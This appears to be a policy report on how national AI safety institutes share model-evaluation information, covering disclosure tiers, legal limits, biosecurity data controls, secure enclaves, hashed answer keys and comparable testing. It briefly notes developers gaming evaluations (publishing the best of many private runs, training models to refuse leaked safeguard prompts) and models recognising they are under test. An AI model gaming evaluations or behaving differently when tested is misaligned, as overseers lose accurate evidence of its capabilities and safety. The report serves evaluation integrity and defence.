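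Some experts want developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an "inability" claim). If the claim is true, there is less to hide. Outsiders also have more reason to check it, because the developer may be relying on it to release the model with fewer safeguards.

Sorting information by result can reveal which models failed. If evaluators name every model that passes and omit the name of any that fails, regular readers will soon work out what an omission means, and they may guess the model from the date. Evaluators could avoid this by fixing the format of the public report before the test, so that good and bad results look alike to the public, but they would then publish less about the safe models.

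### The dispute over elicitation methods

Experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation techniques. The Forum reports that many were in favor, but too few for it to put the techniques in the public tier.

Publishing the methods evaluators used to get the most out of a model helps readers interpret a low score, which means little unless they know how hard the evaluators tried. But attackers can use the same methods, so the decision to publish depends mainly on whether the particular technique is already widely known. Giving a model a search tool is common practice, for example, while an unpublished method of further training might be new to attackers.

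The Forum offers a compromise in which evaluators publish the hours they spent and the general principle, such as tool use, but share the details only with trusted networks. This is reasonable for the public, but institutes trying to reproduce a result or compare scores would need the details privately, because the choice of tools can matter more than the hours spent.

### Information that belongs to someone else

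The Forum's members own much of the information they are sorting. An institute, however, often holds information that belongs to a developer, and has to consider what the developer will do if the institute shares it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) asks which information the British and American institutes have an interest in giving to the Network.

The procedure starts with information that would be useful to share because it builds trust, capacity or consensus. The institute then asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may share it with a close ally. If neither answer is yes but at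 least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

Thurnherr sorts some common kinds of information this way:

- Institutes should share evaluation standards, risk management standards, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about how to run an institute.
- They should decide case by case on preliminary research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models that developers have already released.
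- They should withhold results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and proprietary information such as model weights.

The two schemes differ most on timing. Under the Forum's tiers, a reassuring score is public whether or not the model has been released. Thurnherr would keep the same score from the Network until release, because a leak could help the developer's competitors, and then decide case by case whether to share it. The institute could therefore withhold a score from eight friendly governments even though the developer would willingly publish it in its own report.

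The Forum and Thurnherr also disagree about whom to trust. The Forum puts government agencies in its middle tier without distinguishing between governments. Thurnherr considers the Network in its present form poorly suited to the most sensitive material, and would share it bilaterally or not at all. More recipients make a leak more likely. If each of nine recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%.

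Thurnherr's caution would be less necessary if an institute could compel companies to provide information, because it would then have less reason to fear losing their goodwill. Thurnherr acknowledges this, and also that the categories are too broad, since results on one topic can be much more sensitive than results on another. A chemical weapons result should not follow the same rule as a translation result.

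### The Canadian case for openness

By contrast, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's 2026 paper from ISED (Canada's ministry for innovation and science), argues that evaluators should be as transparent as they can by default. At a minimum, they would disclose the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest.

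Statistical uncertainty limits what evaluation scores can show. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. An institute that receives only the two percentages could easily rank the models wrongly.

The Canadian institute would withhold datasets with safety-critical content, findings about how to defeat safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. It would withhold the test questions to avoid contamination, not because they are dangerous, so an institute may reasonably refuse to share even school chemistry questions.

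The full paper also considers private sharing, which the phrase "selective disclosure" does not suggest. Evaluators could securely send a description of a successful attack on a safeguard to the developer or to government institutions, and ISED gives the members of the Network as an example. They could also share a hazardous dataset with vetted recipients who need it for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else would get an account of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples. This would give the Network much more access than Thurnherr's procedure does, though the paper doesn't explain how to vet recipients or set a deadline for sending anything.

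### Levels for biological data

These schemes sort what evaluators learn about a model. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) instead proposes sorting the data used to train biological AI models. A companion preprint, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out controls for five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

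| Level | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0, the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Usage logs, detection of unusual activity, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Verified identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the use | The same, plus a secure research environment |
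| BDL-4 | Pre-screening | The same, plus stricter identity checks and records of where data came from |

In a secure research environment, approved users bring their software to the data, and only checked outputs leave. Health researchers work this way in England's OpenSAFELY system, though not to train large AI models.

The levels would apply only to new data, because nobody can recall data that is already public. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal that decision. Neither the Forum nor Thurnherr offers a similar deadline or appeal, although an institute waiting for a colleague abroad to decide what is "appropriate" could benefit from both.

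Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an endorsement only of data controls in general. The framework's scientific basis is also provisional. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training, which supports controlling such data. But other models predict some viral traits from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels mostly protect. If that approach works widely, the levels will need revision.

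Controls on data also do not determine who may use the finished model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a separate framework, from the biosecurity programme NTI | bio, that sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and matches checks on users to each level. The commentary's main concern is that universities promote scientists for releasing tools openly and give them little credit for managing access.

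The data levels matter to institutes mainly because test sets for biological models often consist of the kind of laboratory measurements the levels cover. An institute could not email a BDL-3 test set to a colleague, even if both had agreed that it belonged in a trusted tier. It would have to run the colleague's model where the data is held, or use methods that let the colleague compute on the data without seeing it.

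### One report, sorted twice

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased language model on a private set of 100 biology questions. The model does better than the experts, and one of its content filters fails in a particular setting. The institute's report has seven fields.

| Field | Under the Forum's tiers | Under Thurnherr's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Question: what the test investigates | Public | Share with the Network |
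| Model: name and version | Usually public, but private here until the developer fixes the filter | Withhold before release, share afterwards |
| Method: design and elicitation | Outline public, details for trusted networks | Share the general standard, decide case by case on details |
| Score | Usually public, but here perhaps only a general level of risk | Withhold before release, decide case by case afterwards |
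| Threat model | Trusted networks, or private if the potential harm is very great | Decide case by case |
| Failed safeguard | Private until the developer fixes it or a set period ends | Withhold, perhaps share with a close ally |
| Dataset | Private, with a general description public | Decide case by case, or withhold if hazardous or proprietary |

Thurnherr does not discuss threat models or failed safeguards by name, so those two entries come from applying the two questions to them.

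Before release, another member of the Network would learn much more under the Forum's scheme. As a trusted agency, it could receive the detailed method, the threat model and an analysis of the result, whereas under Thurnherr's procedure it could count on little more than the question and the general standard. Both schemes put the tightest limits on sharing information about the failed safeguard, although another government would want this information most urgently if the model were about to reach its citizens. Under the Canadian paper's proposal, the institute could send it to the other members.

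Some fields are also more sensitive in combination. The fact that a filter fails in one setting is fairly harmless by itself, and so is the name of the model, but an attacker who has both knows where to look. The Forum therefore allows trusted networks to learn that some model has an exploitable flaw, without learning which model or how the flaw works. This prompts other institutes to check their own filters but doesn't give them enough information to act against the model concerned.

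### Laws that limit the choice

The law limits which tier an institute can choose, and classification is the strictest limit. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction if its release could damage national security. The order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own test results do not become classified just because they are alarming. Results from the classified testing that CAISI's agreements permit may well be classified from the start.

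Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the individual items do not. A set of several hundred harmless questions could qualify, because the selection shows which steps specialists consider difficult.

When one state gives another a secret, the recipient normally may not pass it on without the first state's consent. Intelligence services call this originator control or the third-party rule, and governments write it into their security agreements. In Britain, breaking the rule can be a crime, because section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for a civil servant to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information from another state without authority. If the US institute gave UK AISI a classified finding about a model, UK AISI could not use it to warn Japan or Kenya without US consent, even if people there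 were already using the model. The originator usually solves this by writing a second, less sensitive version that gives the warning but leaves out the evidence. Preparing that version with the original is much easier than requesting it during an emergency.

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. American, British and EU rules all cover "technology", which roughly means specific information needed to develop or produce a listed item. The lists include pathogens, toxins, precursor chemicals and laboratory equipment. Emailing controlled information abroad can count as an export. Under US rules, showing it to a foreign national inside the country can also count, so a visiting scientist at a joint test may need a licence. A model's test score is very unlikely to fall under these rules, but a detailed answer key or a transcript of the model's dangerous answers might. SecureBio, which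 tests models for developers before release, names export controls among the laws it follows on legal advice.

All three systems largely exempt information that is already in the public domain, but not a document that an institute shows only to selected partners. Sharing a document with trusted networks, the middle tier, can therefore involve more legal work than publishing it, even though sharing it this way is safer. Kenya and Singapore are the only members of the Network outside the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, so transfers to them may need more scrutiny.

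The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both forbid states to help anyone acquire such weapons, but neither prevents defensive testing. Article X of the biological convention calls for the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and Article X of the chemical convention calls for the fullest possible exchange of information on means of protection against chemical weapons. An institute could cite these articles when it shares what it knows about safeguards. Neither convention has a rule written for AI test sets, but a government that let usable weapons instructions spread through careless sharing would have a hard time defending its conduct.

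Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential what they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and material that bears on national security. It also allows them to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The British and American institutes may not qualify, because neither is a regulator. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to obtain information than any other member of the Network, but it could have trouble sharing it.

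Finally, an institute may have promised a developer confidentiality in return for access. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Breaking the promise would also damage the developer's goodwill, which matters because, as Thurnherr points out, an institute without legal powers may not know what information to ask for. This is easiest to deal with when the two sides write the agreement, which could list the findings that may go to named foreign institutes and state how soon.

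### Whether outsiders can check the claims

The main objection to sorting information this way is that secrecy protects bad evidence along with dangerous information. If a developer claims that its model is safe but keeps the test private, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was any good. They also cannot check a claim that a model is dangerous, which a company might make to get attention or a government might make to keep the model from foreigners.

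The worry has precedents. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. No one has shown fraud of that kind in reports on AI models, but these reports leave out a lot. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found all three weak on examples of test material and elicitation details.

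Much of the missing information is harmless, however. Nobody could build a weapon from an evaluator's conflicts of interest, the number of questions in a test or the agreement rate between two markers. McCaslin and colleagues propose 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should disclose. Most are similarly harmless, such as what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose that score before running the test. The proposal also shows how to redact sensitive test examples while keeping them informative. The evaluator removes the organism and the procedure, notes roughly how much text is missing, and states how difficult the question is compared with the rest. Better reporting could therefore answer much of the objection without releasing secrets.

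McCaslin and colleagues suggest attestation for details that have to stay secret. The developer leaves these details out of its public report, gives them to an independent party such as an institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Developers accept the general idea, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

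The value of an attestation depends on what the attester can see and is free to write. A developer can satisfy all 28 criteria with a badly designed test, because the criteria cover reporting, not evaluation quality. An attester who only confirms receipt of the missing pages adds very little. SecureBio's rules are a better model. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable results, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. To decide what is hazardous, it consults outside experts or uses the definitions in its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which grades biological topics by risk. If two institutes used the same definitions, they would at least redact the same information.

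SecureBio also publishes the limits of its work. In its assessment of one OpenAI model, SecureBio wrote that it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, and was therefore uncertain how robust they were. This statement contains nothing hazardous, and readers who see it know not to treat the assessment as proof that the safeguards work.

A national institute that vouches for sealed evidence is not fully independent. UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and the White House has reportedly restricted what CAISI publishes. A second institute in another country, under different pressures, could examine the same evidence and publish its own verdict. A government that had seen none of the evidence would have more reason to believe two verdicts than one, particularly if the institutes were free to disagree in public.

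This would help most with claims of safety, which usually involve less information that must stay secret. Claims of danger are harder to check from outside, because the best evidence for them should not be published. Extra safeguards do not show that tests found a danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added them in 2025 when tests had only failed to rule out a danger. An attesting institute could state whether the tests had demonstrated a danger, without describing the evidence.

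## Using one another's test questions without releasing them

The Frontier Model Forum puts unpublished test material in its most restricted tier, so an institute that followed its advice would rarely send questions abroad. Other institutes would then have to write similar questions themselves, at some expense, or do without them. Four designs could let institutes use one another's questions while limiting who reads them.

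| Design | Who can read the questions | Who holds the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over copies | Every recipient | Whoever runs the test, or the developer | One careless recipient can expose the whole set |
| A host that returns scores | The host, and the developer if the test runs on its servers | The host or the developer | The partner cannot check the questions or the marking |
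| A secure enclave | Only the institute that wrote them | Only the developer | Both sides have to trust the hardware and any code they cannot read |
| Hashed answers | Anyone who has the file | Whoever runs the test | Anyone can recover a guessable answer |

### Handing over copies

Sending a partner the file of test questions is the simplest design and gives the partner the most freedom. The partner can then judge whether the questions are any good, translate them, and rerun them whenever a developer updates its model.

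A file of test questions can leak through theft, a careless upload or ordinary testing. When a test is run through a developer's API, the online connection through which customers use a model, the developer can see every prompt in plain text (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outsiders' tests confidential, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). But a contract cannot rule out an accident, and each new recipient of the file may test several developers' models, which could expose the questions to each of those developers.

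Trask and colleagues cite two studies of benchmark contamination. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates larger models' scores more.

In a capability evaluation, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless restrictions. In a safeguard evaluation, it can make a model look safer than it is, because a developer that has trained its model to refuse the leaked prompts will get an excellent result even if the model still answers a slightly different request.

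### Finding a leak and tracing it

Authors can put a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file of a test set. Developers who want to keep tests out of their training data can search for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on the file. A string of 32 random hexadecimal characters has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed it. Failure to complete the string is much weaker evidence that the model did not train on the questions, because someone may have copied them without the string, or the model may have read the string too few times to memorise it.

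Institutes can also rotate the questions, retiring old ones and bringing in new ones from a reserve. This limits how long a leak matters and helps detect one. If a model gets 80% on 200 old questions and 60% on 200 new ones, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, assuming the questions are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions may be harder. The institutes could check this with an older model whose training ended before anyone circulated the old questions. If it scores the same on both sets, contamination becomes the more likely explanation. Rotation takes a lot of expert time, and some questions have to stay in use so that scores remain comparable from year to year.

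To find out which recipient leaked a set, the author can give each one a slightly different copy. Two equally good wordings for each of 20 questions allow more than a million different copies. Nine partners need only nine, but varying all 20 questions helps identify the source when only part of a file turns up. The author could also add a few invented questions, such as one about the favourite food of an imaginary bird, with a different answer in each copy. A model that gives the answer from Canada's copy was probably trained on it.

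Two recipients who compare their copies can remove the differences, and rewording the questions destroys the first kind of mark. The evidence also shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. For example, Canada's copy may have leaked from a developer whose model the Canadians were testing.

### A host that returns only scores

Under the second design, the institute that wrote the questions (the host) runs them at a partner's request. Suppose Korea's institute wants to know how a chatbot popular in Korea would do on UK AISI's private biology questions. It names the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, and UK AISI runs the test and returns the score. The Korean staff never see the questions. If the model is open-weight, the host can download it and test it without showing anyone else the questions. For a proprietary model, the host needs access from the developer, whose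 servers will probably receive the questions.

Institutes could do this now, without new technology, but the partner has to take the score on trust because it can't tell from the number alone whether the questions were poor or the marking was wrong. The partner could test the host by sending it two models under code names, one strong and one deliberately weakened, and checking that the strong one scores higher. Its scientists could also read a random sample of the questions at the host's office, without taking copies.

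The host should keep count of the requests. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best score. A developer could do the same with a host's private questions unless the host reported every run.

None of this helps if the host stops answering its partners' requests. The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and could presumably also tell the center to refuse foreign requests. A partner that relied entirely on a host would then have no test of its own to fall back on.

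### Questions and model in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. An institute and a developer can put their secrets into the same enclave without showing them to each other. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The institute and the developer agree on a test, and one of them rents the machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
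2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each side compares the code with the one it expects and sends nothing if they differ.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a fake model or fake questions to practise with.
4. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection, together with the code that will handle it, and reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions that cannot send data out.
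5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It is then shut down and its contents deleted.

The institute tests the developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer its questions. This secrecy depends on the chip maker and the cloud provider not working together to break it, and on the hardware having no serious flaws. Researchers have found several such flaws in earlier enclaves.

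The first trial across two organisations took place in 2024 and involved UK AISI and Anthropic. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used stand-ins for the secret material: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for the run. Neither figure is a good guide to how long a real test would take, because the trial used only five questions and a small public model.

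In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent body, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and other subjects. AVERI's staff marked the answers. Singapore's institute then tested the same model with private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

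Trask and colleagues give no scores from either test, so the pilots are evidence only about the procedure. They also admit several gaps. Removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source, and Google's own service signed and verified the report on what software was running.

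Google therefore owned the model, supplied the cloud and vouched for the enclave. The design is meant to protect an institute from a prying cloud provider, so it is less reassuring when that provider is also the developer being tested. The roles were better separated in 2024, when Anthropic provided the model and the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, but there was nothing secret to protect. A convincing trial would need real secrets and an independent cloud provider.

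The extra computing is small, less than 5%. Lawyers and code reviewers take up most of the time. The pilots used a small model on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. OpenMined's work on this has relied on a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving. NIST plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

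Enclaves suit question sets much better than agent tasks. In UK AISI's DNA design task, models downloaded sequences from online databases. An enclave with no outside connection would prevent this unless someone first copied the databases into it. An institute that cannot see the weights also has to trust that they belong to the model the public uses. The developer could make this easier to check by publishing a hash of the weights when it releases the model.

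### Answers stored only as hashes

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes a way to let other people mark their own models without giving them the answers. It works much like a website's login system, which checks a password without keeping a copy of it. The system stores a hash of the password and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types.

Experts write questions with short answers, hash the answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor sends only the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and return hashes of their answers. If enough experts reply and their hashes match, the auditor keeps the question. The auditor can therefore check the quality of the answer key without reading it. The questions are published in plain text with the hashed answers, so anyone can test a model by hashing its replies and looking for matches.

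The scheme does not protect answers that can be guessed. Although a hash cannot be reversed, an attacker can hash every plausible answer and see which one matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two tries. Bricman slows guessing by using a hash that takes about a minute to compute on one core of an ordinary processor. He also mixes the question into each hash so that attackers cannot prepare one table of guesses for the whole set.

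Making each guess take a minute doesn't protect most questions in this field. A ten-statement question from the Virology Capabilities Test has 1,024 possible answers, and one processor core could try them all in about 17 hours. Trying a list of 10,000 candidate answers would take one core about a week, or 100 cores less than two hours.

Language models make guessing even easier because they can put the most likely answers first. If a model's first 20 guesses usually include the right one, an attacker needs only 20 minutes per question. Bricman replies that such a model already holds part of the knowledge, and that the scheme only has to make guessing more trouble than finding the answer elsewhere. The first point is true, but a beginner with 20 plausible answers does not know which one is right, and the hash would show them. Bricman accepts that this has some value to a bad actor.

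The answers therefore have to be obscure, and they also have to be exact, because a reply that differs by one letter produces a completely different hash. The standard name of a chemical could work, but a laboratory protocol or an explanation of why an experiment failed could not, so the scheme excludes much of what institutes most want to test.

The questions themselves stay readable and can draw attention to a dangerous topic. Bricman suggests mixing the sensitive ones with many harmless questions. But if only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while getting every sensitive question wrong. The scheme also cannot stop a developer from lying about its score.

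Hashing could still add a second layer of protection if institutes sent one another hashed answers for the questions that allow it. A leaked copy would then expose the questions but not immediately reveal the answers.

### Why varied authors matter more than many questions

Any of these designs could support a common pool of questions. For instance, several institutes could upload their question sets to one enclave and receive a combined score. Pooling would make the test larger, but having questions from different authors would help more.

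Questions by the same people tend to resemble one another, because the authors read the same textbooks and share ideas about what is difficult. A model that suits one institute's style will do slightly better on all its questions. The standard error of the model's score, as an estimate of how it would do on questions by any competent author, is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

where p is the pass rate, n the total number of questions, m the number per institute and ρ the correlation between two questions from the same institute. Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect.

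Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.6. It would answer two unrelated questions correctly 36% of the time, and a correlation of 0.02 between the questions would raise this only to about 36.5%. The correlation has a much larger effect on the standard error.

| Questions | Design effect | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from one institute | 8.98 | 7.3 points | 45 |
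| 4,000 from one institute | 80.98 | 7.0 points | 49 |
| 25 from each of four institutes | 1.48 | 6.0 points | 68 |
| 100 from each of four institutes | 2.98 | 4.2 points | 134 |
| 40 from each of ten institutes | 1.78 | 3.3 points | 225 |

An institute gains almost nothing by writing ten times as many questions on its own. A government learns more from 100 questions written by four institutes than from 4,000 written by one. For a set of 400 questions, using four institutes instead of one narrows the 95% interval from about ±14 points to ±8.

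The correlation of 0.02 is illustrative. At 0.005, the standard error for 400 questions would be 4.2 points with one institute and 3.0 with four, and at zero, the number of authors would make no difference. Institutes could estimate the real value by measuring how much one model's score varies between authors in a trial pool. Authorship also matters less when an institute compares two models on the same questions, because the effects of the authors' habits on the two scores partly cancel out.

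The calculation assumes that each institute's questions are independent of the others'. If all four institutes hired the same contractor, questions across the whole pool would be correlated and the standard error would return to 7.3 points.

### A biosecurity archive with a gatekeeper

A shared pool also needs someone to look after it and decide who may use it. Biosecurity researchers have already set up such an arrangement for sensitive data, after a study of companies that make DNA to order and check the orders against known dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the checks missed it. Two large suppliers tested their screening software on thousands of the redesigned sequences, and the software failed to detect them, according to a Microsoft Research podcast.

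The researchers worked confidentially for 10 months with suppliers and biosecurity organisations on ways to test and repair the software. They published only once the repairs were in wide use. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in Science in October 2025 and reports that the repairs greatly improved detection of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The researchers did this work on computers, so they could only estimate how dangerous the redesigned proteins would be.

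To decide how much of their data and methods to publish, the researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others urged restraint. The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which releases it in tiers ranging from low-risk summaries to the most critical software.

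According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers seeking access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement tailored to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material once the risk subsides, and to pass the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer run it.

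Microsoft funds the arrangement through an endowment meant to be permanent, but does not state the amount. The endowment gives IBBIS more independence than an annual grant would, because Microsoft cannot threaten to withhold next year's money over a decision it dislikes. However, IBBIS also helped produce the research whose data it guards. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the study's contributors.

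Very little use has been reported so far. When Microsoft described the system at its launch, it gave no numbers for requests, approvals or refusals, and no deadline for decisions. The arrangement has shown that a leading journal will accept restricted data and that a company will pay for the restriction. A count of requests and waiting times would help show whether outside scientists can get the data quickly enough to check the study.

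Institutes could copy much of the IBBIS system for a pool of test questions, particularly the written purpose, the committee and the plan for a successor. IBBIS gives approved users copies of its data, which can still support new research after many people have read them. But a test question loses its value once a developer trains on it, so a custodian of test questions would do better to run the tests itself or use an enclave, and release only the results.

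### Shared tests and shared blind spots

If institutes all rely on the same questions, they may all miss the same danger. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and argues that institutes should duplicate some work so that several examine the same problem independently. A shared test can also be hard to correct once many governments have built their procedures around it.

If four institutes each write their own test, and each test has an independent 30% chance of missing a particular danger, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1%. The chance rises to 30% if they all use one test of the same quality. Their results would also agree, and ministers could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. A leak of the shared test would spoil it for all four institutes.

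Separate tests would not be fully independent. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the weaknesses researchers most often study in DNA screening software tend to affect several tools at once, because they stem from changes in biological knowledge and problems in public data. Institutes that recruit from the same small group of specialists and read the same papers could likewise miss the same things, even if they never shared a question.

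Without a shared test, an institute with no biologists would often have no test at all, and would then miss every danger. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the larger institutes. If UK AISI and CAISI stopped writing their own questions, everyone would lose a useful check.

A larger pool would not solve this by itself. The standard error measures uncertainty about the kinds of question that authors write, so it does not account for topics that nobody thought of. Each institute that has the resources should therefore write some questions before it looks at anyone else's and keep part of its set out of the pool. When a model does well on the common questions and badly on one country's private ones, or the reverse, the institutes have a specific discrepancy to investigate. The cause might be a leak, a bad answer key, or a danger that the other authors overlooked.

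## Joint tests and comparable results

Two institutes can report different scores for the same model simply because they ran the test differently. They have to rule this out before they look for a leak or an overlooked danger. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that, in its first joint exercise, three institutes gave one model the same school maths questions. Each institute showed the model eight worked examples first, but their initial scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

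### Why one model gets different scores

A model's answers depend on how the evaluator sets up the test. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before each question, the evaluator may ask for a careful expert's answer or leave out any mention of the task. The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model works before it answers, and more effort usually raises both the score and the cost. A model with a search tool or scientific software can solve problems it would get wrong from memory.

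The rule for counting attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent.

| How the institute counts | Reported score |
|---|---|
| One attempt per task, or the average of several | 30% |
| Solved if at least two of three attempts succeed | 22% |
| Solved if any of three attempts succeeds | 66% |
| Solved if any of ten attempts succeeds | 97% |

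All four numbers are correct, though the higher ones matter mainly for users who can recognise a good attempt.

Scores can also differ because of how answers are marked, especially when a second language model acts as the judge. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones would give a score of 65%. A strict judge that accepts 85% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones would give the same answers a score of 53%.

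Safeguards can produce a gap of similar size. If a model can correctly answer 70% of the questions but refuses a random fifth of all the questions, it scores about 56% when refusals count as wrong. It scores about 70% if the evaluator leaves out the refused questions or the developer switches the refusals off.

Institutes' test conditions can also differ without their knowledge. A company that hosts a model may store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, or limit the length of the text the model can read, so the same model performs worse on one server than on another. Results still vary somewhat even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero.

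### What a report has to fix or state

*Best Practice*, which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, recommends that institutes comparing models always use the same marking criteria and judges. It recommends holding prompts and settings constant only for some purposes. It says evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that suits one may hide the ability of another.

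Tests for dangerous capabilities are usually meant to measure the most a model can do. Two institutes would therefore make their results comparable more by matching the effort they put into elicitation, such as staff time and computing, than by matching the wording of their tests.

The table below combines the Network's advice on what to document with the list in the Canadian institute's paper. The last column is a suggestion for a test in which several institutes look for one model's best performance.

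| Field | What the report gives | Fix in advance or just state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, and the ability the test is meant to measure | Fix |
| Test set | Name, version, exact subset, languages, number of questions, whether public or private | Fix |
| Model | Exact version, who hosted it and any known hosting details | Fix |
| Prompts | System prompt, question template and worked examples | State |
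| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and limits on output | State, with a common budget |
| Tools | Software, internet access and the agent's set-up | Fix |
| Attempts | Number per question, and how the evaluator combined them | Fix |
| Marking | Criteria, judge model and its prompt, and how far people checked the marks | Fix |
| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempts to get round them | Fix |
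| Elicitation record | What the evaluator tried, dropped and kept, and why | State |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals and known limitations | State |
| Irregularities | Bugs, cheating, and signs that the model knew it was in a test | State |
| Interests | The evaluator's relationship with the developer | State |

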